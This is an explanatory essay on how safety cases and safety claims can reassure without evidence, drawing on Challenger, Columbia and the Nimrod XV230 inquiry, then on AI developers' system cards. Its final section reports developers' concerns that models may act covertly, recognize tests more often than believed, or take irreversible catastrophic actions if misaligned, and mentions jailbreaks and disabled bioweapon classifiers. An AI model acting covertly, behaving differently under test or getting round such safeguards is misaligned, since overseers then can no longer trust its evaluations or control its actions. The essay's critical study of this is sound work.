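Ladkin did see one way regulation itself could bias an assessor, through vague wording. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lets a company reuse old software if it has "adequate documentation" that dangerous faults are unlikely, and if the new setting is "sufficiently close" to the old one. Most companies don't know what these phrases require. When assessors tell them, they protest that nobody has that kind of material, and the assessors come under pressure to accept less. The company has usually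 already chosen the software, so the vague wording lets the two sides bargain over how much evidence is enough.

There is little evidence on how much worse the bias is under safety cases than under the alternatives. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, call Leveson's worry about confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They add that good evidence is rare for other safety methods too, and that the useful question is whether, and under what conditions, safety cases work better than the alternatives.

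### Checks that reassure whatever they find

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, examine what a safety activity can show, whereas the dispute so far has been about what people believe. They call it "probative blindness" when an activity provides unwarranted assurance of safety. They identify instances of it in historical accidents and say it is also evident in everyday safety work.

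A little arithmetic shows how an activity can reassure people without telling them much. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system is safe, and a review passes 99% of safe systems but also 95% of unsafe ones. The system passes. The chance that it is safe is now:

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.904

The review has raised the engineers' justified confidence from 90% to 90.4%. If it had passed only 20% of unsafe systems, it would have raised that confidence to about 98%. Either review might take six months and produce 500 pages, and a manager who saw only the word "passed" couldn't tell them apart.

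If a top-level claim is so vague that almost no finding can contradict it, reviewers will pass unsafe systems nearly as often as safe ones. The same will happen if nobody is willing to reverse a decision already taken, even when the claim is exact, because the reviewers will find some way to pass the system. The two problems reinforce each other, since a team that can't change the decision has good reason to avoid a claim that might require changing it.

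This can happen in good faith. The engineers in the example may have designed an honest review without asking how an unsafe system would fare in it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* includes Leveson's broader criticism of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

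### Challenger: prove that it will fail

Before each Space Shuttle flight, NASA's managers and contractors had to certify that the vehicle was ready and justify flying with any known problem. NASA did not write safety cases for the Shuttle, but these justifications served much the same purpose.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal properly in the cold. Thiokol recommended in writing against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts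 died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that his side had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. Normally the contractor had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol similarly told Congress that its engineers "could not prove that it was unsafe" to fly below 53°F. Failing to prove that a launch is unsafe is a weak reason to go ahead, but it was enough once launching had become the default.

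The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had taken place at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. But among all flights, with and without damage, all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three out of twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest launches were all among the seven with damage. These figures don't prove that Challenger would fail, but they would have made it very difficult for Thiokol to show that a launch in near-freezing weather was safe, if NASA had asked it to.

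The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch flawed. The senior officials who made it didn't know about the recent problems with the O-rings, Thiokol's original advice against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. By the time the assurance from lower levels reached them, it had become so general that it left out the dispute.

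The joint had been a problem for years. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk". Thiokol held that the condition was undesirable but acceptable, which is close to Kelly's formula for an apologetic safety case. In July 1985 NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launching. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

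NASA had strong reasons to keep flying. Congress and the White House wanted a reliable schedule and internationally competitive launch costs in the near term, and redesigning the joint would have delayed both. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or *should have known*, that the joints were hazardous. This finding leaves their motives uncertain, because they may have concealed a danger they knew about or convinced themselves that the joints were safe.

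### Columbia: how a hazard became a maintenance problem

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The original design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the shuttle. But foam came off on most flights, the shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, traced how a violation of the design requirements became an accepted risk.

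The clearest example came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, when a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit and dented one of the boosters. NASA had classified every earlier loss of foam that it knew of from that area as an "in-flight anomaly", which required the programme to deal with the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. A group that analysed the launch photographs wanted the same classification for the October loss. Managers instead told the team responsible for the tank to find the cause and propose a fix, and let the next shuttle fly in the meantime. They later moved the team's deadline to February 2003, after Columbia was due to return.

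NASA was trying to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and senior managers treated the date as firm. The board thought this pressure might have influenced how they handled the October strike. It is hard to be more definite, because no one seems to have written that the foam should be reclassified to protect the schedule, and the managers could point to a long record of flights that had survived foam strikes.

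That record was less reassuring than it looked. About 110 shuttle flights had taken off without foam causing a disaster, but if each flight had carried a 1 in 100 chance of one, there would still have been about a 33% chance of getting that far safely. The past flights could rule out a very high risk, but they couldn't show that the risk was low enough to stop worrying.

Columbia's engineers were in the same position as Thiokol's. Cameras had recorded the foam strike, and a team of engineers wanted images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers asked whether there was a mandatory requirement for the images. The engineers couldn't show that the damage was serious enough to require them without first seeing it, and NASA's managers didn't pursue the request. The board remarked that this reversed the usual burden of proof, because engineers had to prove that the shuttle was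 unsafe.

The team relied partly on a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone deeper than the thickness of a tile. The engineers discounted this because the model had tended to overestimate damage in tests, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in those tests. A prediction of shallow damage would presumably have reassured them too. This looks like probative blindness in Rae and Alexander's sense, though the engineers did report their uncertainty. The managers paid more attention to the reassurance than to the doubts.

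### Vaughan's account

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had mostly followed their own rules. Even the waivers that had looked like violations turned out to be a normal, documented procedure. She had started with a suspicion similar to one readers may have about both accidents, that managers knew the danger and gambled with other people's lives.

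She called what had happened the "normalization of deviance". Engineers first saw hot gas erode an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. They investigated, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. The next time they saw erosion, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each judgement was only slightly more permissive than the one before, and each became part of the evidence for the next. By 1985, people who would at first have refused to fly with such damage had come to expect it. On Vaughan's account, the decision and its justification developed together, and no safety argument was written to cover up a single earlier decision.

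Vague wording would have made this drift easier. The claim "The O-rings will not erode" would have been false from 1981, and somebody would have had to withdraw it, whereas "The joint is an acceptable risk" could stay the same while its meaning changed. But using numbers didn't prevent the drift. In one experiment, an O-ring failed only after engineers cut it about three times as deep as the worst erosion they were then discussing, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The figure measured how much erosion a ring could survive, but Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. Likewise, a bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load.

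Vaughan's account fits Challenger's engineers better than a cover-up does, because several who opposed the last launch had accepted erosion on earlier flights. It fits less well with the commission's finding that NASA minimized the joint problems in briefings as those problems grew worse. Vaughan thought this was largely a side effect of each level in a big organization condensing the information it passes up. Under either explanation, a senior official would have heard little more than the word "acceptable".

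The Columbia board adopted much of Vaughan's thinking, but normalization doesn't fully explain one email in its evidence. After the October 2002 foam strike, NASA had justified the next launch partly on the grounds that nothing had changed and that foam had never endangered a shuttle. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's last mission, looked at that reasoning again while the crew was in orbit and called it "lousy" in an email to the head of the shuttle programme. She could evidently recognize a bad safety argument, though she may still have believed that the foam was harmless.

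## What did the Nimrod inquiry find?

The inquiry found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, and the deaths of the 14 people aboard. The people who produced the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, left much of the analysis unfinished and signed off the safety case anyway. The manufacturer deliberately concealed how much was unfinished. Savings targets and a belief that the work was only paperwork help explain why the Ministry of Defence didn't notice.

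Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, which was in the lower fuselage, and the aircraft exploded. In December 2007 the government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, including the safety case. His team interviewed hundreds of witnesses before he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Some of his staff were on loan from the ministry he was investigating, but London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* considered his independence beyond doubt, partly because he named the people he thought incompetent.

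### Why people thought the Nimrod was safe

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the Review's executive summary, traces the hazard to three design decisions spread across twenty years. The original Nimrod of 1969 had a duct that carried hot air across the aircraft to start its engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system that ran on the same air, which kept the duct at around 400°C in flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which meant a fuel tank could overflow.

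Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow. It would have escaped through a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through joints near the duct. The Military Aviation Authority points out in its manual that the valve and the duct would both have been working as designed. An analysis limited to parts that might break could easily have missed this. The second most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling, a more conventional failure.

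The people who worked on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But when that work began in 2001, all three design flaws had been present together for only about 12 years, and the RAF had started flying the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s. The RAF had also already lost three Nimrods in other accidents, including one whose crew had to ditch it with a fire they couldn't put out. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

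### Hazard H73

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000.

Hazard H73 was the risk of fire from the hot duct. BAE left it "Open", meaning the work on it was unfinished, and "Unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. BAE left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the two groups overlap. For many hazards, it only vaguely recommended "further work".

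These labels were accurate, and a careful reader of the reports could have seen that the analysis had a large gap. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly. According to the executive summary, BAE "deliberately did not disclose" the scale of the unfinished work. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

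QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing, and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the safety case and hadn't read the reports carefully. The team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the team had no adequate basis for that rating and that the risk plainly wasn't tolerable.

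Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, accepted at the inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake. He said that if the team had known then what it knew now, it would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly. His evidence is in a BBC report reposted in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum.

Much of the safety case was precise but wrong. The Military Aviation Authority lists several examples. The safety case claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct, but there wasn't one. It claimed that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It treated the duct's insulation as a safeguard without noting that some sections had gaps in their insulation and others had none.

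They also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The Nimrod fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006. At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would require some 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. Even if the figure was for a single coupling, and each aircraft had 300 of them, 30 leaks a year would require 11 aircraft flying day and night.

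The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at its base, RAF Kinloss in Scotland, could have corrected most of these claims. But none of them had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Precise claims are easier to refute than vague ones, but only if someone who knows the facts reads them.

### What each party gained

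BAE got its customer to accept an unfinished job as finished. If it had disclosed the open hazards, the project team could have sent the work back, which would have taken more time and perhaps money. The executive summary says that the concealment was deliberate and raised questions about the company's ethical culture, but it doesn't say that BAE was trying to avoid having the work sent back, or mention a payment that depended on the sign-off. So ignorance can't explain what BAE left out at the meetings, though it may explain many of the errors in the reports, which Haddon-Cave attributed to poor planning and rushed work.

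BAE may also have thought the safety case was good. A notice quoted in *Nimrod Information*, another forum thread, says the safety case won a bronze award in the BAE chairman's innovation scheme, but the thread gives no source for the notice. If the notice is genuine, BAE rewarded its staff for a safety case that had missed the fatal hazard.

QinetiQ avoided the work of reading the reports and a possible argument with its customer, the ministry. This is an inference, but it fits Haddon-Cave's description of QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

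By accepting BAE's work and calling H73 "Tolerable", the project team completed a task it had little time for. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* documents the pressure on the team. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry told its logistics organization, which included the project team, to cut its output costs by 20% by 2005/06. Several rounds of reorganization followed. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 the ambitious ones had to master their budgets.

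Baber's team also had to support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and to keep the old aircraft flying because the new ones were late. He said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained why Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles gave the safety case too little attention, but didn't excuse it.

This is good evidence that savings targets distracted the team, but weaker evidence that anyone chose the word "Tolerable" to save money. A busy manager might accept a reassuring label because he hasn't read what is behind it. He might also prefer the label because the alternative is an expensive modification or a grounded fleet. The chapter supports the first explanation more directly.

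The RAF had in effect already decided to keep the Nimrod in service and had no replacement ready, so a safety case that found a catastrophic fire risk would have been very inconvenient. But few of those involved seem to have expected it to find one. Haddon-Cave summarized the affair as "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and of these only cynicism implies that somebody knew better.

### Paper safety

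Haddon-Cave thought the wider military regime had put "paper safety" ahead of real safety. Its safety cases were mostly thick, glossy documents written by consultants, who declared equipment safe when it wasn't. He considered these documents worse than useless because they gave people a false sense of security.

Haddon-Cave listed twelve common defects. Many safety cases were too long, hard to understand and out of proportion to the risks, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The ministry's project teams routinely outsourced safety cases to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and maintained it had little say. Safety-case writers searched decades-old design documents, an exercise he called "archaeology", and ignored how the aircraft had aged. Auditors checked that people had followed the process and paid less attention to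 whether the argument was sound. Once finished, the safety case went unused.

The last two defects concern the conclusion. Authors wrote safety cases merely to comply with the rules, and these tended to "give the answer which the customer or designer wants", namely that the equipment was safe. They also argued that it was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, which made the safety case a self-fulfilling prophecy. Haddon-Cave later warned that the diagrams many authors use can encourage this, and that authors must make sure the logic determines the answer and not the other way round.

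He also suggested that consultants often made safety cases long for "invoice justification" and to give them a "thud factor". The financial motive could explain obscure writing as well as length, since a customer who can't follow 500 pages can't easily say which pages were unnecessary. The list doesn't show how common each defect was, and most of the defects could result from habit or lack of skill.

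Haddon-Cave acknowledged that the criticisms were not new. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He wanted the ministry to keep them, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases".

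### "Tolerably safe"

After the crash, the ministry switched off the hot-air system in flight but kept the fleet in service. It also asked QinetiQ to assess the Nimrod's fuel system. QinetiQ's October 2007 report made 30 recommendations. According to posters in the forum thread on the crash, it also contained the phrase "tolerably safe".

On 4 December 2007 the defence secretary, Des Browne, gave the House of Commons a simpler version, that QinetiQ had confirmed the fuel system was "safe to operate" in light of the measures taken since the crash. The report came out only after a freedom of information request. Angus Robertson, the MP for the area around RAF Kinloss, told the Commons in July 2008 that, according to the report, the aircraft would not be fully safe until the ministry had carried out all 30 recommendations. By then the ministry had accepted 21 and was still implementing them.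 Six others concerned air-to-air refuelling, which Nimrods no longer did, and three were still under consideration.

The phrase came up again at the inquest in May 2008. Group Captain Hickman, who by then led the project team, said that the Nimrod was "tolerably safe but not ALARP", according to a poster in the thread who was in court. This meant that the team had not yet reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry complained that Hickman had been "misrepresented", but its correction, as quoted in another post, was about the timetable. The ministry said he had promised to finish most of the recommendations, not all of them, by the end of 2008. The date later slipped to June 2009, according to a press release posted in the thread after Robertson's debate.

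"Tolerably safe" seems to have once had a definition. A ministry procedure of September 2002, BP 1201, required a safety case to show that equipment "remains tolerably safe (targets achieved and ALARP demonstrated)". Hickman's statement contradicts itself under that definition. The phrase was gone from the procedure by September 2005, but project teams kept using it. A poster with experience of several of these teams says they used it for risks that were tolerable but not necessarily ALARP, and presented this as an achievement even though the rules required ALARP.

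Haddon-Cave objected that there was no such thing as "tolerably safe but not ALARP". In his view, a risk was either both tolerable and ALARP, or intolerable. The ministry's own standards were less clear. Defence Standard 00-56, for example, used "tolerable" for a middle band of risks, which an operator could accept only after showing that they were ALARP.

As on an oil platform, a risk can be below the maximum and still not be ALARP, because a cheap modification would reduce it further. An engineer could therefore call it "tolerable but not ALARP" and mean specifically that it has passed one of two tests. Haddon-Cave was right that passing one test isn't enough, but under the standard, a risk could pass one and fail the other.

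Anyone who didn't know about the second test would probably take "tolerably safe" to mean safe enough. This made the phrase useful to a ministry that wanted to keep the fleet flying. That doesn't show the ministry chose it to mislead, since its engineers may have been using their own jargon.

Drafts of the QinetiQ report might help to settle this. One poster alleged that QinetiQ sent the ministry a draft for comment in September 2007, that somebody then added "tolerably safe", and that the ministry said all copies of the draft had been destroyed. The allegation is unverified, but if true, it would be unusually direct evidence of strategic ambiguity in a safety document. Another poster asked how the first knew that the phrase had been added, but found it "all too believable" that the ministry had requested it.

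### The coroner and the Review's critics

The coroner, Andrew Walker, was more critical than Haddon-Cave later was. He concluded that the Nimrod had been unairworthy since it entered service in 1969 and that the fleet should not fly until it met the ALARP standard, as Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* reports. The ministry rejected this within minutes of his summing-up, according to Robertson. In a statement carried by DefenceTalk, Bob Ainsworth, the armed forces minister, apologized to the families for the ministry's failings but said that the head of the RAF had reaffirmed that the Nimrod was airworthy.

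Haddon-Cave thought Walker had misunderstood ALARP. He also rejected Walker's finding on the source of the fuel and Walker's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He attributed the problems to structure, culture and procedure rather than to indifference at the ministry.

The dispute over ALARP was about whether an operator may keep flying while it makes improvements. Haddon-Cave held that the law allows a reasonable time for them. Some readers of the Review replied that he had misread the legal test. When judges mention time, they mean the time an operator would have to spend on a precaution, which is weighed against its benefit, not a grace period.

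There is a better argument for Haddon-Cave's conclusion. Suppose a modification will take six months to fit, and each crew member's risk of death without it is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 1 in 10,000 over the six months. Grounding the fleet would remove that risk but would also stop its operations in Afghanistan. If that loss is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, flying in the meantime could be ALARP. But the ministry would have to make this comparison for those six months, and the phrase "tolerably safe" doesn't show that it had.

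*BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that BAE first responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), BAE also accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its "internal processes and procedures", and apologized unreservedly for them. That wording fits a missed check better than a deliberate decision to withhold information from the customer.

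*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaigner's website, argues that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong period. It traces the failures to an RAF supply policy developed in 1987, which it says ran down the airworthiness system throughout the 1990s, and accuses him of ignoring evidence of this and dating the decline from 1998. It also partly defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited a continuous safety case from his predecessors, found that there wasn't one, and did more than they had by commissioning the work.

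The page is one-sided, but some of Haddon-Cave's own evidence supports it. In July 1998, before the cuts he blames could have taken effect, an RAF team reported that the Nimrod force had too few people, declining experience and too much work, and that safety surveys over the previous two years had found the same. Officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The savings targets therefore can't have started the decline, though Haddon-Cave may well be right that the pressures became markedly worse after 1998.

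## How do frontier AI developers word their safety determinations?

When describing a new model's most serious risks, Anthropic and OpenAI usually say that the risk is low, that the model hasn't reached a danger threshold, or that they can't rule out that it has and have therefore added safeguards. The claim that the risk is low is the hardest of the three to contradict. The companies are often fairly exact about the harm, but less exact about how much risk they would accept and how sure they are.

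These conclusions are safety determinations, and they serve as top-level claims. Developers publish them in system cards, long documents released with a new model that describe the tests on it. Each developer defines the thresholds in its own framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also regularly publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its models and is structured much like a safety case.

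### "The risk is low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, explains the harm. A misaligned system with access to sensitive assets could do something irreversible that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. People might not notice such an action at the time, and investigators might not be able to trace a later catastrophe back to it.

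Anthropic has changed its risk wording in response to evidence. In July 2026, it said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". By September it had changed its assessment to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave. But a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk had gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. A reader also can't tell how much of the change was due to higher risk and how much to lower confidence, which are separate questions in the five-part test.

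Risk can also rise while the wording used to describe it stays the same. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the model's alignment risk very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The comparison is candid, and it shows that "very low" covers a range of risk levels.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims and grades most of them with phrases such as "unlikely". The third claim is that severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four subclaims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

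Weaker claims can add up to a stronger one if the evidence behind them is independent. Suppose you start with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, which is odds of 1 to 4. Two tests then give reassuring results, each three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it isn't. If the results are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 36, or about 3%. If the second only repeats the first, the odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8%. Anthropic's subclaims draw on its experience with earlier models and training processes and on its tests of the current models, and this evidence could easily overlap. Readers can't do this calculation with terms like "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". With numbers, they could ask how much overlap Anthropic had assumed, much as a reader of RobotCorp's draft could add up the shares of risk.

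The Risk Report gives a better account of what would overturn its conclusion. In the limitations section, Anthropic considers that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, that these abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Evidence for any of these would weaken the argument, but the word "low" doesn't commit Anthropic to how much evidence it would take to change the rating to "moderate".

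### "The threshold has not been reached"

A developer that says a model is below a threshold commits itself to more than one that makes a vague safety claim, because the threshold has a written definition. Others can refute the claim by showing that the model meets the definition, though how easy this is depends on the definition.

Anthropic's most exact test concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says it has not measured "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops its models. If work that used to take Anthropic twelve months now took six because of AI, and this continued, the claim would be false. The wording still leaves some room for argument, because "sustained" could mean two months or a year, and a company that has also hired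 researchers and bought chips has to work out how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Anthropic also applies a looser test, whether the model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and says the model remains far from doing so.

Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, did some of that testing. It had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR wrote the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR said that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". "Consistent with" is therefore accurate, but a hurried reader could think that METR had checked the threshold.

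Two months later, Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If you treat 1.9 as the median of that estimate and 3 as its 95th percentile, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is a little over 40%. METR may not have been measuring quite what Anthropic means by sustained acceleration, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. But because Anthropic had used a 2× figure in September, Mowshowitz could compare it with an outside estimate, which he could not have done if Anthropic had said only that "the risk is low".

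A model crosses Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team using the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. This definition is clear about the harm and the user, but the limit is harder to apply because few people have watched a world-leading specialist develop a weapon and could judge whether a model had done as well.

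Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. Its reasons were that the model was weak at generating new ideas, had poor strategic judgement, misjudged technical details, and made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. These reasons partly answer the fifth question, since finding that the model lacked these weaknesses would undermine the verdict. Anthropic still restricted the model's help with some advanced biology, as it had for Mythos 5.

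Some verdicts rest on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic also noted that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly in biology from Mythos 5.1, which had shown modest gains over its predecessors. Comparisons save work, and Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies for models that don't advance the frontier. But a series of modest gains can become a large one. Five successive gains of 10%, for example, total 61%. NASA's engineers compared each eroded O-ring with erosion they had already accepted, and a developer could make the same mistake if it stopped checking new models against the original threshold. Anthropic did check Opus 5.5 against the weaknesses it had listed for Mythos 5.1.

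A model can score in the range associated with a threshold without the developer concluding that it has reached the threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 with its safety training removed planned and ran simulated influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from one another and its targets weren't real people. That is a sensible reason, since a high score on an easy test is weak evidence, though a low score would be reassuring. It also means that this test could support a claim that the threshold had not been reached, but could hardly overturn one.

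### "We cannot rule it out, so we apply safeguards"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

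Anthropic still uses this form for CB-1, its lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known weapons. But in the Mythos 5.1 card, it states the conclusion with three different degrees of confidence. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". In the main findings, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and it conservatively treats this one as if it does. After presenting the test results, it writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A journalist who read only the summary would report a firmer finding than one who read the test results.

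The difference may not matter for a decision about safeguards, because Anthropic applies them in all three cases. The main attraction of the form is that the developer can guard against a dangerous ability without waiting for proof of it, and a mistake about the ability leads to unnecessary caution rather than unprotected release. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold once the right protections are in place.

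The safety determination then depends on the safeguards. Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, fast responses to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and security against theft of the model. Anthropic believes these measures make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". So a claim that began with a defined threshold ends with "low", though "not negligible" is a useful warning that Anthropic doesn't consider the problem solved.

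A reliable jailbreak for weapons work, theft of the model, or the discovery that the safeguards didn't cover everyone would count against this claim. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its August Risk Report. The bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors may well be less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but a reader can't tell from "we apply classifiers" which conversations the classifiers screen.

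*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. Anthropic continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help with weapons. Three weeks later, it said it was releasing Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". That sentence alone doesn't specify how much the safeguards block, or whether they are the ones Fable 5 had in June or the looser ones it had by late August. If the removed blocks were all false alarms, the two sets would protect the public equally well, but anyone checking the claim would still need to know which set to test.

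Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, gave a shorter explanation. It says that Fable's "strong" cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. It does not say how uncertain the company is about the threshold or that any risk remains.

### OpenAI's plainer wording

OpenAI has made at least one determination that fits none of the three forms, because it said outright that a model had reached a risk threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. OpenAI explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into new attacks on many well-protected systems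 without a human directing each step.

This determination is more precise than most of the others because it specifies the ability, the kind of target and the amount of human help. "Many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation, but a sceptic could test Astra on a set of hardened systems.

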